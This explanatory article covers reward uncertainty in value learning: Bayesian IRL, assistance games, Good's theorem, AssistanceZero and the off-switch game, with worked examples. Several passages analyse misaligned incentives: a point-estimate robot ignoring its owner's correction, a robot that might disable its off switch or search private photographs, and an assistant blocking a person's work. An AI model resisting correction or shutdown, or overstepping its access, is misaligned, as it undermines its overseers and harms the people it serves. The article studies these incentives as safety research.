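# Reward uncertainty in value learning, and when it collapses to a point estimate

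## What it means for an AI to be uncertain about its reward

Value learning is a branch of AI safety research that studies how a machine could infer what people want from what they do, so that nobody has to write the goal down in advance. In one approach, called reward uncertainty, the AI holds a probability distribution over possible goals, chooses actions based on the whole distribution, and updates it as evidence comes in. Researchers who favour this approach expect such a machine to ask before it acts and to accept correction, because a person's objection is evidence about the goal. Critics reply that the machine will eventually have nothing left to learn, and will then lose its reasons for caution.

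Both sides argue in the vocabulary of the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of planning. It has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state once the agent has acted. A reward function R attaches a number to each state, or to each state and action. In value learning that number measures how good things are for the human. A policy π is a rule that picks an action in every state, and its value is the total reward it can expect to collect, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

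V(π, R) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ]

The optimal policy for R is the one with the highest value. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies R and an algorithm searches for that policy. If R is wrong, the algorithm can find the optimal policy and the result can still be useless. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in which a vacuum robot is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, so its best policy is to repeatedly dump the dirt out and clean it up again.

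### Why a single estimate resists correction

The natural fix is to let people correct the machine. It keeps a best guess at the reward, acts to maximise that guess, and replaces it with a better one whenever someone complains. This approach has a flaw that can be shown in one line of algebra.

Let R₁ be the machine's current guess at the reward function and R₂ its guess after the correction, with optimal policies π₁ and π₂. If the correction goes through, the machine will follow π₂ from then on; if it doesn't, the machine will continue with π₁. Today it scores both futures with R₁, the only reward function it has. By the definition of an optimal policy, V(π₁, R₁) is at least as large as V(π₂, R₁), so the correction can never raise the machine's score and will usually lower it. Suppose a tidying robot earns 10 points a day under R₁ for clearing the papers off a desk. It expects the owner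 to object tomorrow, after which it would leave the papers alone and earn nothing under R₁. Over a week, it would lose 70 points by heeding the objection. If it would lose only 5 points by ignoring the owner, then ignoring the owner gives it the higher score.

The fault is that the robot ranks plans by a reward function it can already predict it will discard. Reward uncertainty fixes this by having the robot assign some probability to "the owner wants a clear desk" and some to "the owner needs those papers", then choose the policy with the highest expected reward over both. The owner's objection is evidence about which is true. Since the robot scores well only by doing what the owner actually wants, it benefits when the owner can object. The off-switch game models how the same reasoning can give an AI grounds to let a person switch it off. This approach fails if the distribution leaves out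 the possibility that the papers matter, or if the robot misinterprets the objection.

### Reading a reward off a choice

To hold a distribution over rewards, a machine needs a way to infer reward from behaviour. The study of this problem began as inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which reverses planning by taking behaviour and returning a reward function that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) gave methods for IRL and identified the main obstacle, degeneracy, which means that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. A function that gives every state zero reward is always one of them, because under it all behaviour is equally good. Ng and Russell used heuristics to pick one function, preferring those that most sharply separated the observed policy from the alternatives.

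*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) keeps the many reward functions that could explain a demonstrator's behaviour instead of choosing one. In its opening example, the demonstrator's preferred action from one state leads back to that state or to either of two others, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. A high reward at any of the three would explain the behaviour, and nothing in the data favours one over the others. The paper concludes that the answer to an IRL problem should be a probability distribution over reward functions.

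The machine uses Bayes' rule to compute its distribution over reward functions. It starts with a prior, the probability it assigns to each reward function before seeing any evidence. It also needs a likelihood, the probability that a person with a given reward function would do what this person did. It multiplies the two for each reward function and rescales the results to sum to one. This gives the posterior, the updated probability of each reward function.

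Most of the field models the likelihood with a noisily rational human, who usually picks the better option and errs more often when the options are close. The probability of a choice is proportional to exp(value/β), where β sets the amount of noise, from no errors as β approaches zero to random choice as it grows very large. Ramachandran and Amir write the same model with α = 1/β and count everything the person can expect to gain afterwards by acting well as part of an action's value. They also assume that the demonstrator is pursuing reward rather than exploring, and that the demonstrator follows a fixed policy, which lets them treat each observed action as independent evidence and multiply the likelihoods together.

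For example, a household robot might consider two reward functions for its owner. Coffee is worth 2 points more than tea under the first and 1 point less under the second. The prior is even and β is 1. The owner then makes herself a coffee. The probability of that choice is e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88, under the first reward function and 1/(1 + e), or 0.27, under the second. The posterior for the first is therefore 0.88/(0.88 + 0.27), or about 77%. If she makes coffee again, it rises to 91%.

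These figures depend heavily on β. With β at 10, the same first coffee moves the robot only from 50% to 54%, while with β at 0.1, one cup makes it almost certain. The robot learns most by assuming a flawless human only when the human's choice separates the candidate reward functions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied the assumed noise in a simulated navigation task and found that the robot did best at an intermediate setting. A robot learns nothing from behaviour it assumes is random, but if it assumes the behaviour is perfect, it runs into degeneracy again, because many reward functions share the same best route and the person has no way to signal which one she has.

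Many applications need a single reward function, so they replace the posterior with a point estimate. Ramachandran and Amir discuss the usual choices: the posterior mean, which minimises expected squared error; the median, which minimises expected absolute error; and the most probable function. They prove that when the demonstrator's policy is optimal and fully specified, Ng and Russell's original algorithm is equivalent to choosing the most probable function under a particular prior. They prefer the mean because these posteriors tend to have several peaks, and the highest may represent the rest poorly. The choice can matter a good deal. Suppose a robot assigns 90% probability to a guest enjoying a dish with nuts (worth 1 point) and 10% to the guest being allergic (worth −50). Under the most probable reward function, the robot should serve the dish. Under the mean, the dish is worth 0.9 −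 5 = −4.1 points, so the robot should not serve it.

### From value learners to the assistance game

In Bayesian IRL the machine watches first and acts later, if it acts at all. Daniel Dewey's "Learning What to Value" (2011) put the distribution inside the agent that acts. As the LessWrong entry *value learning* recounts, Dewey thought that an ordinary reinforcement learner would chase its reward signal even where the signal and human values came apart, and he proposed an agent that considers a whole pool of utility functions, each weighted by its probability. A LessWrong discussion, *value learners and wireheading*, describes how the agent decides. It runs through every possible future history h of its actions and observations and picks the action a with the highest

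Σ P(h | a) · Σ P(U | h) · U(h),

where the first sum runs over histories and the second over utility functions U. Each future counts according to how likely the action makes it, and the agent judges that future by the beliefs about utility it would hold if the future came about.

All the difficulty is in P(U | h), the rule that turns experience into beliefs about what is valuable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues supplied one such rule by including the person in the model. They began with two complaints about plain IRL. The first is that if a human wants coffee in the morning, a robot that infers her reward function and adopts it as its own will want to drink coffee itself rather than bring her one. This is easy to fix by keeping the robot's objective fixed as reward for the human, so that only its knowledge of that reward changes. The second, deeper complaint is that IRL assumes the person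 behaves as though nobody were watching, but someone with a new robot in the kitchen would do better to explain the steps and show it where the spare coffee is kept.

Their model is the assistance game, which they named cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL. (Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, now uses "assistance game" for a wider family and CIRL for its simplest member.) A CIRL game has these parts:

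- a set S of world states, and a set of actions for each player, A_H for the human and A_R for the robot;
- a transition rule T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) for the next state;
- a set Θ of reward parameters, and one shared reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ);
- a joint prior P₀ over the starting state and θ, which both players know;
- a discount factor γ.

The game starts with the first state and θ drawn from P₀. Only the human sees θ. At each step, the human and the robot both see the state, act, earn the same reward, and see each other's actions. The robot's policy may depend on past states and actions but not on past rewards, which would reveal θ. A solution is a pair of policies, one per player, that maximises the expected discounted reward.

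Because the human and the robot receive the same payoff, their interests don't conflict. They differ only in that the human knows the reward and the robot doesn't, which gives the human an incentive to teach and the robot an incentive to learn, without either incentive being added explicitly. In the paper's example, an office needs paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human goes first and can make two items, in any mix. The robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind, and the game ends. If θ = 0.49, a human acting alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But two staples would lead the robot to make 90 more, worth 45.9 to her, while one of each would lead it to make 50 of both, worth 50. She therefore makes one of each, giving up 0.02 on her own items to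 gain 4.1 on the robot's. In general, making two staples yields a total of 92(1 − θ) and making one of each yields 51, so she switches at θ = 41/92. By symmetry, she makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92.

One paperclip and one staple would imply that θ is exactly one half if the human were ignoring the robot, but only that θ is somewhere near one half if the human is teaching. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) identifies this as a distinctive feature of assistance games, where the robot's belief update depends on the human's entire policy as well as the action it observes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in the navigation task, over 500 randomly drawn reward functions. The robot inferred a reward closer to the true one, and earned more true reward, when a simulated human chose instructive routes than when she took the best route for herself.

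They also proved that the posterior over θ contains everything the robot needs from the past, so some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief. That reduces the two-player problem to a planning problem for one agent with a hidden variable, which is far easier than the general case but still very hard. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) reduced the computation by a further exponential factor and dropped the requirement that the human be rational.

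Russell, a co-author of the 2016 paper, turned the idea into a general programme. He listed three principles in talk slides (2017) and restated them in the book *Human Compatible* (2019). The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and it ultimately learns about them from human behaviour. The slides had "values" where the book has "preferences". Russell justifies this approach in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* by noting that people cannot necessarily articulate what they value, so the technology has to respond to values that nobody has stated. Rohin Shah, summarising the book in his *Alignment Newsletter*, matches each principle to a part of the game. The shared reward function is the human's, only the human sees θ, and the robot learns by assuming that the human acts to bring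 about what she prefers. The second principle covers only the machine's initial uncertainty, and most of the later dispute is about what happens afterwards.

### What the game is for

In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2019), Hadfield-Menell described CIRL as a definition of how "a human and a robot system together can be rational" when preferences are fixed and the world is fully observable, not as a design for a machine that would solve the alignment problem. Most of AI borrowed its ideal of rationality from economics, where a single agent pursues its own goal. CIRL instead defines rationality by how well the person and the machine do together. Hadfield-Menell said that the model is inaccurate and that he does not claim real preferences are fixed. He suggested that the parameter θ is closer to what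 moral philosophers call welfare than to preference in the everyday sense.

In a later interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI X-risk Research Podcast, he said more bluntly that assistance games are mainly a tool of analysis. Given a strategy for the person, a strategy for the robot and assumptions about the environment, one can use the theory to work out how well the two will do together. He said that declaring current technology the solution to an assistance game would not meaningfully reduce existential risk, because present methods of inference cannot track the kind of uncertainty that a dangerous system would need to track. Economists have similarly learned a good deal about people from expected-utility theory, though no actual person maximises expected utility and the theory does not explain how to build a person.

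Practice so far supports his view. *AssistanceZero* (2025) says few people train assistants this way because planning under uncertainty about rewards has a reputation for being computationally intractable, and because the method needs an accurate model of how humans respond. Without one, the assistant may serve real people badly. The usual alternative is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a chat assistant to produce answers that people rate highly. *AssistanceZero* objects that this gives the assistant no incentive to stay uncertain about the user's goal, and that it discourages clarifying questions because the training rewards a single reply that looks good. Theoretical work continues nonetheless. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), for instance, studies a version that the human and assistant play over many rounds, with a preference attached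 to each round.

### Belief and behaviour can collapse separately

A machine that starts with a distribution over reward functions can end up acting on a single one in two different ways, and arguments about reward uncertainty often go wrong by conflating them.

One kind of collapse is in belief, when accumulating evidence concentrates the posterior on one candidate reward function. In the example above, ten coffees in a row put the odds at roughly 140,000 to 1 for the reward function that favors coffee. The robot is then certain for practical purposes, though it may be certain of the wrong reward function.

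The other kind of collapse is in behaviour. The posterior stays as wide as before, but the machine acts exactly as it would if it were certain of the mean reward function. Ramachandran and Amir proved the theorem behind this. For a fixed policy π, the expected total reward is a weighted sum of the rewards of the individual states, with weights w(π) that record how often and how soon the policy visits each one. Because the weights don't depend on the reward function R, the policy's average value over the posterior is w(π) · E[R], which is its value under the mean reward function. A policy that is optimal for the mean reward function therefore also has the highest average value over the posterior, however wide the posterior is.

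Hadfield-Menell and colleagues apply the result to the paperclip office. Suppose the human's first move tells the robot only that θ lies between 0 and 1/3, with every value equally likely. With nothing more to observe, the robot acts as though θ were 1/6, the mean, and makes 90 staples. It is still uncertain about θ, but that uncertainty no longer affects what it does.

The theorem assumes that the policy is fixed in advance and does not depend on later evidence about the reward. If the robot can watch the human again and adjust, its behaviour will vary with the true R. The weights then vary too, so the average of the product is no longer the product of the averages. Collapse in behaviour therefore depends on the robot's situation as well as its beliefs, and a change in the situation can undo it. Suppose there are two robots in the office before the human has made anything. The first has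 the uniform prior over θ, and the second is certain that θ is one half. If they are told to produce at once, both make 50 of each. If the human makes two staples before they start, the first robot lowers its estimate of θ and makes 90 staples, while the second attributes the staples to human error and still makes 50 of each.

A machine whose beliefs have collapsed will also behave as if it has a single reward function, but a machine can behave that way while its beliefs are still uncertain, as the first robot shows. The claim that an AI will stop deferring to people once it has learned all it can requires only that its behaviour collapse, so the claim can be true of a machine that is still very unsure what people want.

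## When uncertainty changes what the AI does

Whether a wide distribution over rewards affects an AI's behaviour depends on what the AI can still find out before it acts. Suppose a robot has to paint a room and is considering two reward functions for the owner. Under reward A she loves blue and hates green, and under reward B she loves green and hates blue. She finds beige tolerable under both. The robot assigns a 55% probability to A.

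| Colour | Worth under A | Worth under B | Expected worth at 55% on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 10 | −10 | 1 |
| Green | −10 | 10 | −1 |
| Beige | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If the robot can't reach the owner, it has to choose from the table. A robot that uses the most probable reward function, A, as its point estimate would paint the room blue and expect 10 points. A robot that averages over both reward functions would value blue at 0.55 × 10 − 0.45 × 10 = 1 and paint the room beige.

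Now suppose the robot can phone her to ask for her favourite colour. She will answer truthfully, but the robot loses 1 point for calling because she is busy. The colour she names is worth 10 points, so calling is worth 9, far more than the robot can expect from choosing a colour without asking.

### When there is nothing left to learn

A robot doesn't have to be cautious or uncertain to paint the room beige. A robot that was sure blue is worth 1, green −1 and beige 2 would also choose beige. Neither A nor B describes an owner with those tastes, but with no phone, this robot and the uncertain one behave identically.

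By Ramachandran and Amir's theorem, the same is true of any expected-reward maximiser that can learn nothing more. Writing the proof as a swap of two averages shows where the result can fail. Let P(R) be the probability of each reward function, R̄ the mean reward function, and E_π the average over the histories of states that policy π might produce. Then

Σ P(R) · E_π[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + … ]
= E_π[ Σ P(R)R(s₀) + γ Σ P(R)R(s₁) + … ]
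= E_π[ R̄(s₀) + γR̄(s₁) + … ]

where each Σ runs over reward functions. The first line is the policy's expected reward under the whole distribution, and the last is its value under the mean. The step between them is linearity of expectation, which says that the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the order of averaging doesn't matter.

The swap is valid only if a given policy produces the same histories, with the same probabilities, whichever reward function is true. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats the equivalence as well known and notes that it assumes the agent cannot learn anything more about its reward function. The paper argues that an off switch violates this assumption, since a person's decision to press it is evidence about what she wants.

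The result also requires the agent to maximise expected reward. A risk-averse agent's choices depend on the spread of possible rewards as well as the mean, so it can behave differently from an agent that uses only the mean, even when there is nothing left to learn.

Less obviously, averaging also requires the candidate reward functions to share a scale. Suppose someone doubles every number under B. An owner with reward B would still make all the same choices, even between gambles. But green is now worth 0.45 × 20 − 0.55 × 10 = 3.5 on average and beige 0.55 × 2 + 0.45 × 4 = 2.9, so the robot paints the room green, although it still thinks A is more likely. A designer who wants the robot to act on the mean therefore has to decide both what the owner would prefer under each hypothesis and how strongly.

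### What an answer is worth

The proof fails at the swap if the robot can phone the owner. Under the policy "call, then paint the colour she names", the history ends with a blue room if A is true and a green room if B is true. The second robot, which is certain of the mean reward, would never pay for the call, because nothing the owner said could change its estimate of the reward.

Before the first robot has its answer, the spread of its beliefs affects whether it seeks more information and which options it keeps open. Once it has the answer, it goes back to maximising mean reward, now under its updated distribution.

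The general result about such decisions is Good's theorem, which the British statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. It states that free information never lowers the expected utility of someone who will use it well. The proof is short. Let U(a) be the utility of action a, let a₀ be the best action on present evidence, and let e stand for a possible answer. After hearing e, the agent takes whichever action then looks best, and a₀ is still available, so

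max E[U(a) | e] ≥ E[U(a₀) | e],

where the maximum is over actions. This holds for every answer. Weight each side by the probability of the answer, P(e), and add up:

Σ P(e) · max E[U(a) | e] ≥ Σ P(e) · E[U(a₀) | e] = E[U(a₀)].

The left side is the expected utility of listening first, and the right side is that of acting now. The difference between them is the value of information, which is positive if some possible answer would make another action strictly better than a₀ and zero otherwise.

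The argument predates Good. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces it to a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, in which she asked why people prefer probabilities based on more data, and to a then-unpublished note by the philosopher Frank Ramsey. The note was later published as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey, 1990), and its preamble describes collecting evidence as a gamble with one's own expectations. Asking for an unreliable answer is a gamble of this kind. Suppose the robot is 90% confident in A, so it expects 8 points from blue, and the owner names the right colour only nine times in ten. The chance that she says "green" is 18%, and the robot would then be split evenly between A and B, with beige as its best choice at 2 points. The chance that she says "blue" is 82%, and the expected value of blue would then rise to about 9.76 points. The gamble is worth 0.82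 × 9.76 + 0.18 × 2, or about 8.36 points, which is slightly more than 8. The robot should take a free answer, even though the answer might leave it expecting much less than it does now.

Good assumed that the agent learns something for certain, such as that the owner said "blue". On a bad line, the robot might only become fairly sure of what she said. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends Good's proof to that case, using Richard Jeffrey's rule for updating on uncertain evidence.

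*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* is more critical. Its opening calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false", and the paper examines what the proof presupposes. The proof assumes, among other things, that getting the answer does not itself change what the actions are worth. A robot choosing a surprise present violates this assumption by asking the owner what she would like, because the present is worth less to her once she knows it is coming. One can keep the theorem by counting the spoiled surprise as a loss caused by asking, but then the theorem does not cover this question, because it applies only when asking causes no such loss. The theorem is also limited for value learning because it concerns only what the agent expects given its own beliefs. If the robot misunderstands how the owner's words relate to her wishes, it will still expect to gain from every conversation, and it may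 be wrong.

### When the robot stops asking

Real questions cost something, so the robot has to compare the value of an answer with its price. Let p be the robot's confidence in A. Blue is worth 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10. Between 40% and 60% confidence, beige is the best colour to choose unaided. Above 60%, blue is. Calling is worth 9 throughout, so the robot calls until

20p − 10 = 9, or p = 0.95.

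At 96% confidence in A, the AI expects 9.2 from painting the room blue straight away, so it no longer calls. By symmetry, it stops calling and paints the room green once its confidence in A falls below 5%.

The robot's behaviour has collapsed to a point estimate, although its belief has not fully done so. At 96% confidence, it still assigns a 4% chance to the owner hating the colour it is about to paint the room. It acts exactly as if it were certain because the expected benefit of removing the remaining doubt is too small to justify doing so.

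The 95% threshold depends on the cost of a call and on the stakes. If a call costs c points, and c is less than 8, the robot stops calling once its confidence reaches 1 − c/20. At a cost of 0.1 it keeps calling until it is 99.5% sure, and at a cost of 4 it stops at 80%. Above 8 points it never calls, because even at 50% confidence the answer would only raise its expected score from 2 to 10. Higher stakes raise the threshold. If every colour were worth ten times as much and a call still cost 1 point, the robot would keep calling until it was 99.5% sure.

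The robot also stops asking sooner if it thinks the owner's answers are less reliable. If she names the right colour nine times in ten, following her answer is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, or 7 after subtracting 1 for the call, so the robot stops asking at 85% confidence instead of 95%.

The robot asks because the answer raises its expected reward, so nobody has to program it to ask. But it also has no built-in preference for asking her over using other sources. If it could learn her favourite colour for half a point by going through her private photographs, it would score higher that way, unless its candidate reward functions included her dislike of being spied on. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in their model, where the off switch is the only source of information about the objective. They note that if other sources were available, a robot might have reason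 to disable the switch, gather the information elsewhere, and only then decide what to do.

### Learning first and acting later

Many systems first infer a reward function from human feedback and then use a separate algorithm to optimise it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, developers usually fit a reward model to people's comparisons and then train the assistant to score well on it. An assistance game merges the two stages, so a single policy decides at each moment whether to act, watch or ask.

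*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Rohin Shah, Pedro Freire and colleagues, 2020) argues for merging reward learning and acting. The main argument resembles the proof of Good's theorem. An agent that can mix learning and acting freely can still learn the reward first and then optimise it. The best mixed policy therefore can't do worse than the best two-stage one, assuming both have the same model of the human and can carry out the same actions. The paper gives examples in which the mixed policy does better.

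In one of these, a robot bakes a pie while its owner is at work and can't answer questions. The robot doesn't know which filling she wants, but every pie needs a crust, so it makes the crust and asks about the filling when she gets home. The painting robot can gain in the same way. Suppose it can't reach the owner until noon, the walls need a morning of sanding and priming whatever the colour, and starting that work at noon would lose 3 points to delay. A robot that has to settle on a reward function before it does anything can paint the room beige now, for 2 points, or wait for an answer and earn 10 − 1 − 3 = 6. A robot that can act while it is still uncertain primes the walls, phones at noon and earns 10 − 1 = 9.

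The mixed policy also lets the robot ask only the questions that matter for the job. A robot that learns a reward function for the whole house in advance might ask about ten rooms, losing a point for each question, and then find that only one needs painting. If it can ask as it goes, it asks one question and loses one point. It can also learn from what the owner does during the job. If she moves green curtains into the room while the robot is sanding, that is evidence about which colour she wants, but a system that has finished learning can't use it.

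Practical two-stage systems often repeat their stages. This updates the estimate, but each plan still treats the current estimate as final. The robot has no reason to wait until noon to paint the primed walls unless its plan accounts for the answer it will get then.

Some evidence about preferences is almost useless to a robot that simply optimises the reward it has inferred. Shah, in *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, studied robots that learn from how people have already arranged their surroundings. For example, an unbroken vase in the middle of a busy room suggests that people have been walking around it. But because people have already shaped the room to suit themselves, the inferred reward strongly favours leaving everything as it is, which Shah calls a "status quo bias". His remedy is to put the robot in an assistance game, where it uses the state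 of the room to form an initial distribution over rewards and revises that distribution as the person tells or shows it what she wants changed.

The argument for merging compares the best possible policies but doesn't address how hard they are to find. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* describes an early project in which simulating the human was fairly easy but working out the robot's optimal policy was hard. Developers can also test a separate reward model before anything acts on it, a practical advantage that the comparison of optimal policies leaves out.

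### A test in Minecraft

Researchers had mostly studied assistance games in small grid worlds with around ten possible reward functions or fewer. *AssistanceZero* applied the method to a far larger problem, a version of Minecraft in which a person and an assistant build a house together and only the person can see the plan. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each holding one of ten block types (including air), and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. Both players earn a point for each correct block they place or remove and lose a point for each wrong one. The assistant can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. It can't ask questions, so it has to learn the plan by watching the person build.

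The assistant can do some of the work with very little knowledge of the plan. It can dig out the foundation as soon as the person has marked its outline, whereas decorations depend on details that it may not learn until late. Considered on its own, a block is worth placing once the assistant is more than 50% sure that it belongs there, because placing a right block gains as much as placing a wrong one loses.

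The researchers first trained an assistant with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a policy directly in response to rewards, but it built essentially none of the house. The researchers believe the rewards were too noisy, because they depended on the human's actions as well as the assistant's, and even a sensible guess about the plan was sometimes wrong. Early in training, the clearest pattern was that touching blocks lost points, so the policy learned to leave them alone. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, and adding a training signal for placing the correct ones, raised its share of the house to 7%. But the researchers warn that rewarding an assistant only for its own actions could be dangerous, because it may gain by stopping the person from doing work it could do itself.

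The AssistanceZero algorithm separates predicting the plan from deciding what to do about it. It builds on AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, which uses a neural network to guide a search through possible moves. AlphaZero's search requires the result of each move and a measure of how good it is. For an assistant, both are unknown because they depend on a plan it can't see. So the researchers trained the network to also predict, from the history of play, what the human will do next and which type of block belongs in each cell. The block prediction serves as the assistant's distribution over reward functions. The search uses both predictions to estimate where a sequence of actions would lead and what it would be worth.

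With the same simulated human, this assistant built 27% of the house and cut the human's building actions from 200 to 158, and the pair completed more of the plan than the human did alone. Switching off the search after training didn't change the results, so the advantage over PPO comes from what the network learned from the search during training rather than from extra computation when choosing actions.

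The choice of simulated human mattered a great deal. Value learning usually assumes a noisily rational human, and the researchers trained one model that approximates this assumption. It predicted real people's actions badly and built much too fast, completing 79% of a house in three minutes, while human subjects completed 25%. A model that imitated recorded play predicted people well but built too slowly because its small errors accumulated. The researchers chose a model that combined imitation with planning, which completed 26% in three minutes and predicted real actions nearly as well as pure imitation.

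They then used this combined model to compare the finished assistance-game assistant with two others based on how companies train language models. The first learned to predict human building actions and acted only when it was confident, like a code-completion tool. The second started from the first and learned to copy an expert human assistant, which corresponds to the supervised fine-tuning that usually comes before reinforcement learning from human feedback. The simulated human needed 245 actions when working alone, 240 and 241 with the two imitators, and 179 with the assistance-game assistant.

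Human participants found the assistance-game assistant more helpful than the fine-tuned one. Each participant built the same house five times, once for practice and then, in random order, alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with the assistance-game assistant and with a human expert. They rated helpfulness on a five-point scale, giving the fine-tuned assistant 1.7 on average, the assistance-game assistant 3.1 and the expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with the assistance-game assistant than alone. Participants were impressed by how this assistant handled corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others itself.

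This is good evidence that planning under reward uncertainty can work on a problem with an enormous number of possible goals. It is weaker evidence that combining learning and acting beats doing them in turn, because neither imitator infers a reward function and then optimises it. The researchers also left out a full version of reinforcement learning from human feedback. They explain that it would require people to judge single actions out of context, and it isn't clear how anyone would decide whether a step left was more helpful than a step up.

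### From building blocks to language models

*AssistanceZero* also sketches how the same method might train a chat assistant. Each message would count as an action, and the hidden reward would be a written description of the user's task. One language model would play the user, and another would judge at the end of the conversation whether the assistant had completed the task. An assistant trained over whole conversations would have reason to ask a clarifying question early on, since the answer could raise its final score. For a coding assistant, the goal could be a set of tests, some of them hidden from the user. The assistant would then be rewarded for fixing bugs that the user had missed, but not for fooling the user into thinking the program worked. This all depends on a simulated user who responds as real users do, and the Minecraft results show that a plausible model of a person can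 easily fail to do so.

Theorists have also studied how quickly an assistant can learn. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* introduces assistance regret, which compares the total reward the human and assistant earn over many rounds with what they would have earned under the best pair of policies chosen in hindsight. The paper gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for these repeated games, in which the assistant sees only the human's actions.

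Other researchers prefer to help people without estimating their rewards. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) points out that inferring a reward function requires a model of that function, and that even a slightly wrong model can lead to catastrophic behaviour. It instead trains assistants to increase a person's empowerment, which is roughly how much her actions can influence what happens later. The approach has since been applied to language models. A survey page, *Assistance games, assistive agents*, lists "Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans", by Evan Ellis, Vivek Myers and colleagues, among recent work. For the painting robot, empowerment might mean leaving the walls primed and the paint cans within the owner's reach, which avoids a wrong guess about the colour but leaves her to paint the room.

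## Why an uncertain AI may let itself be switched off

The painting robot phoned its owner because her answer was worth the trouble of calling. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues designed the off-switch game to apply the same reasoning to a harder case, in which the owner may answer by switching the robot off. As Russell points out, most goals give a machine some reason to prevent this, because it can't achieve them once it is off. Analyzing the game shows when uncertainty about the goal gives the machine a stronger reason to leave the switch alone.

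### Three moves and a veto

A robot is considering an action that is worth U to a human. She can recognise a bad action when she sees one, but she can't write her preferences down, so the robot has only a probability distribution over U. It moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the human, for a payoff of U. Disabling the off switch is one way to do this.
- It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0.
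- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead, for a payoff of U, or presses the switch, for a payoff of 0.

Both players receive the same payoff, as in any assistance game. Scoring shutdown as 0 only fixes the scale, so a positive U means the action is better for her than doing nothing.

Russell illustrates the game with a hotel booking, and *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) extends the example. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average. Otherwise she refuses and the result is worth 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. The extra 8 points come from avoiding a 40% chance of a booking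 she would refuse, with an average loss of 20.

The robot's incentive to defer, written Δ, is the expected payoff of waiting minus that of the better alternative:

Δ = E[ π(U) · U ] − max{ E[U], 0 }

Here π(U) is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead when it is worth U to her. For the hotel, Δ is 18 − 10 = 8.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' first theorem assumes a rational human, who approves the action whenever U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise. Δ is then never negative, and it is strictly positive if the robot assigns some probability to the action being good for her and some to its being bad.

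To prove this, let G be the expected gain from the good cases, Pr(U > 0) · E[U | U > 0], and let L be the expected loss from the bad ones, Pr(U < 0) · E[−U | U < 0]. A robot that acts at once gets both, for a total of G − L. A robot that switches itself off gets 0. A robot that waits gets G, because the human stops the bad cases and lets the good ones through. Waiting therefore beats acting by L and beats shutdown by G, so

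Δ = min{ G, L }.

Neither quantity can be negative, and both are positive if the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. For the hotel, G is 18 and L is 8.

The proof holds however confident the robot is. The robot also has no reason to switch itself off, which was a problem in earlier work. Nate Soares and colleagues had tried to make a robot accept shutdown by adding a term to its utility function, but the best they could get was a robot that was indifferent between disabling its switch and pressing it.

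A robot gains by leaving a human the switch only if it treats her choice as connected to U. If the switch were operated at random, the action would go ahead with a fixed probability p, whatever its value. Waiting would then be worth p · E[U], which can never exceed the larger of E[U] and 0.

### How fast the incentive shrinks

The theorem guarantees that Δ is positive, but Δ can still be small. Suppose Rob now thinks that Alice would value the hotel at anything from −10 to 90, so it is 90% sure that she wants it. Booking at once is worth 40. Asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so Δ has fallen from 8 to 0.5.

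The pattern is easier to see if the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ. When μ is positive and the human is rational, Δ is equal to L, the expected loss that her veto prevents:

Δ = σφ(μ/σ) − μΦ(−μ/σ),

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ its cumulative distribution. With μ fixed at 1, the formula gives these values:

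| Standard deviation σ | Chance that the action is bad for her | Incentive to defer Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 0.40 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.004 |
| 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.000002 |

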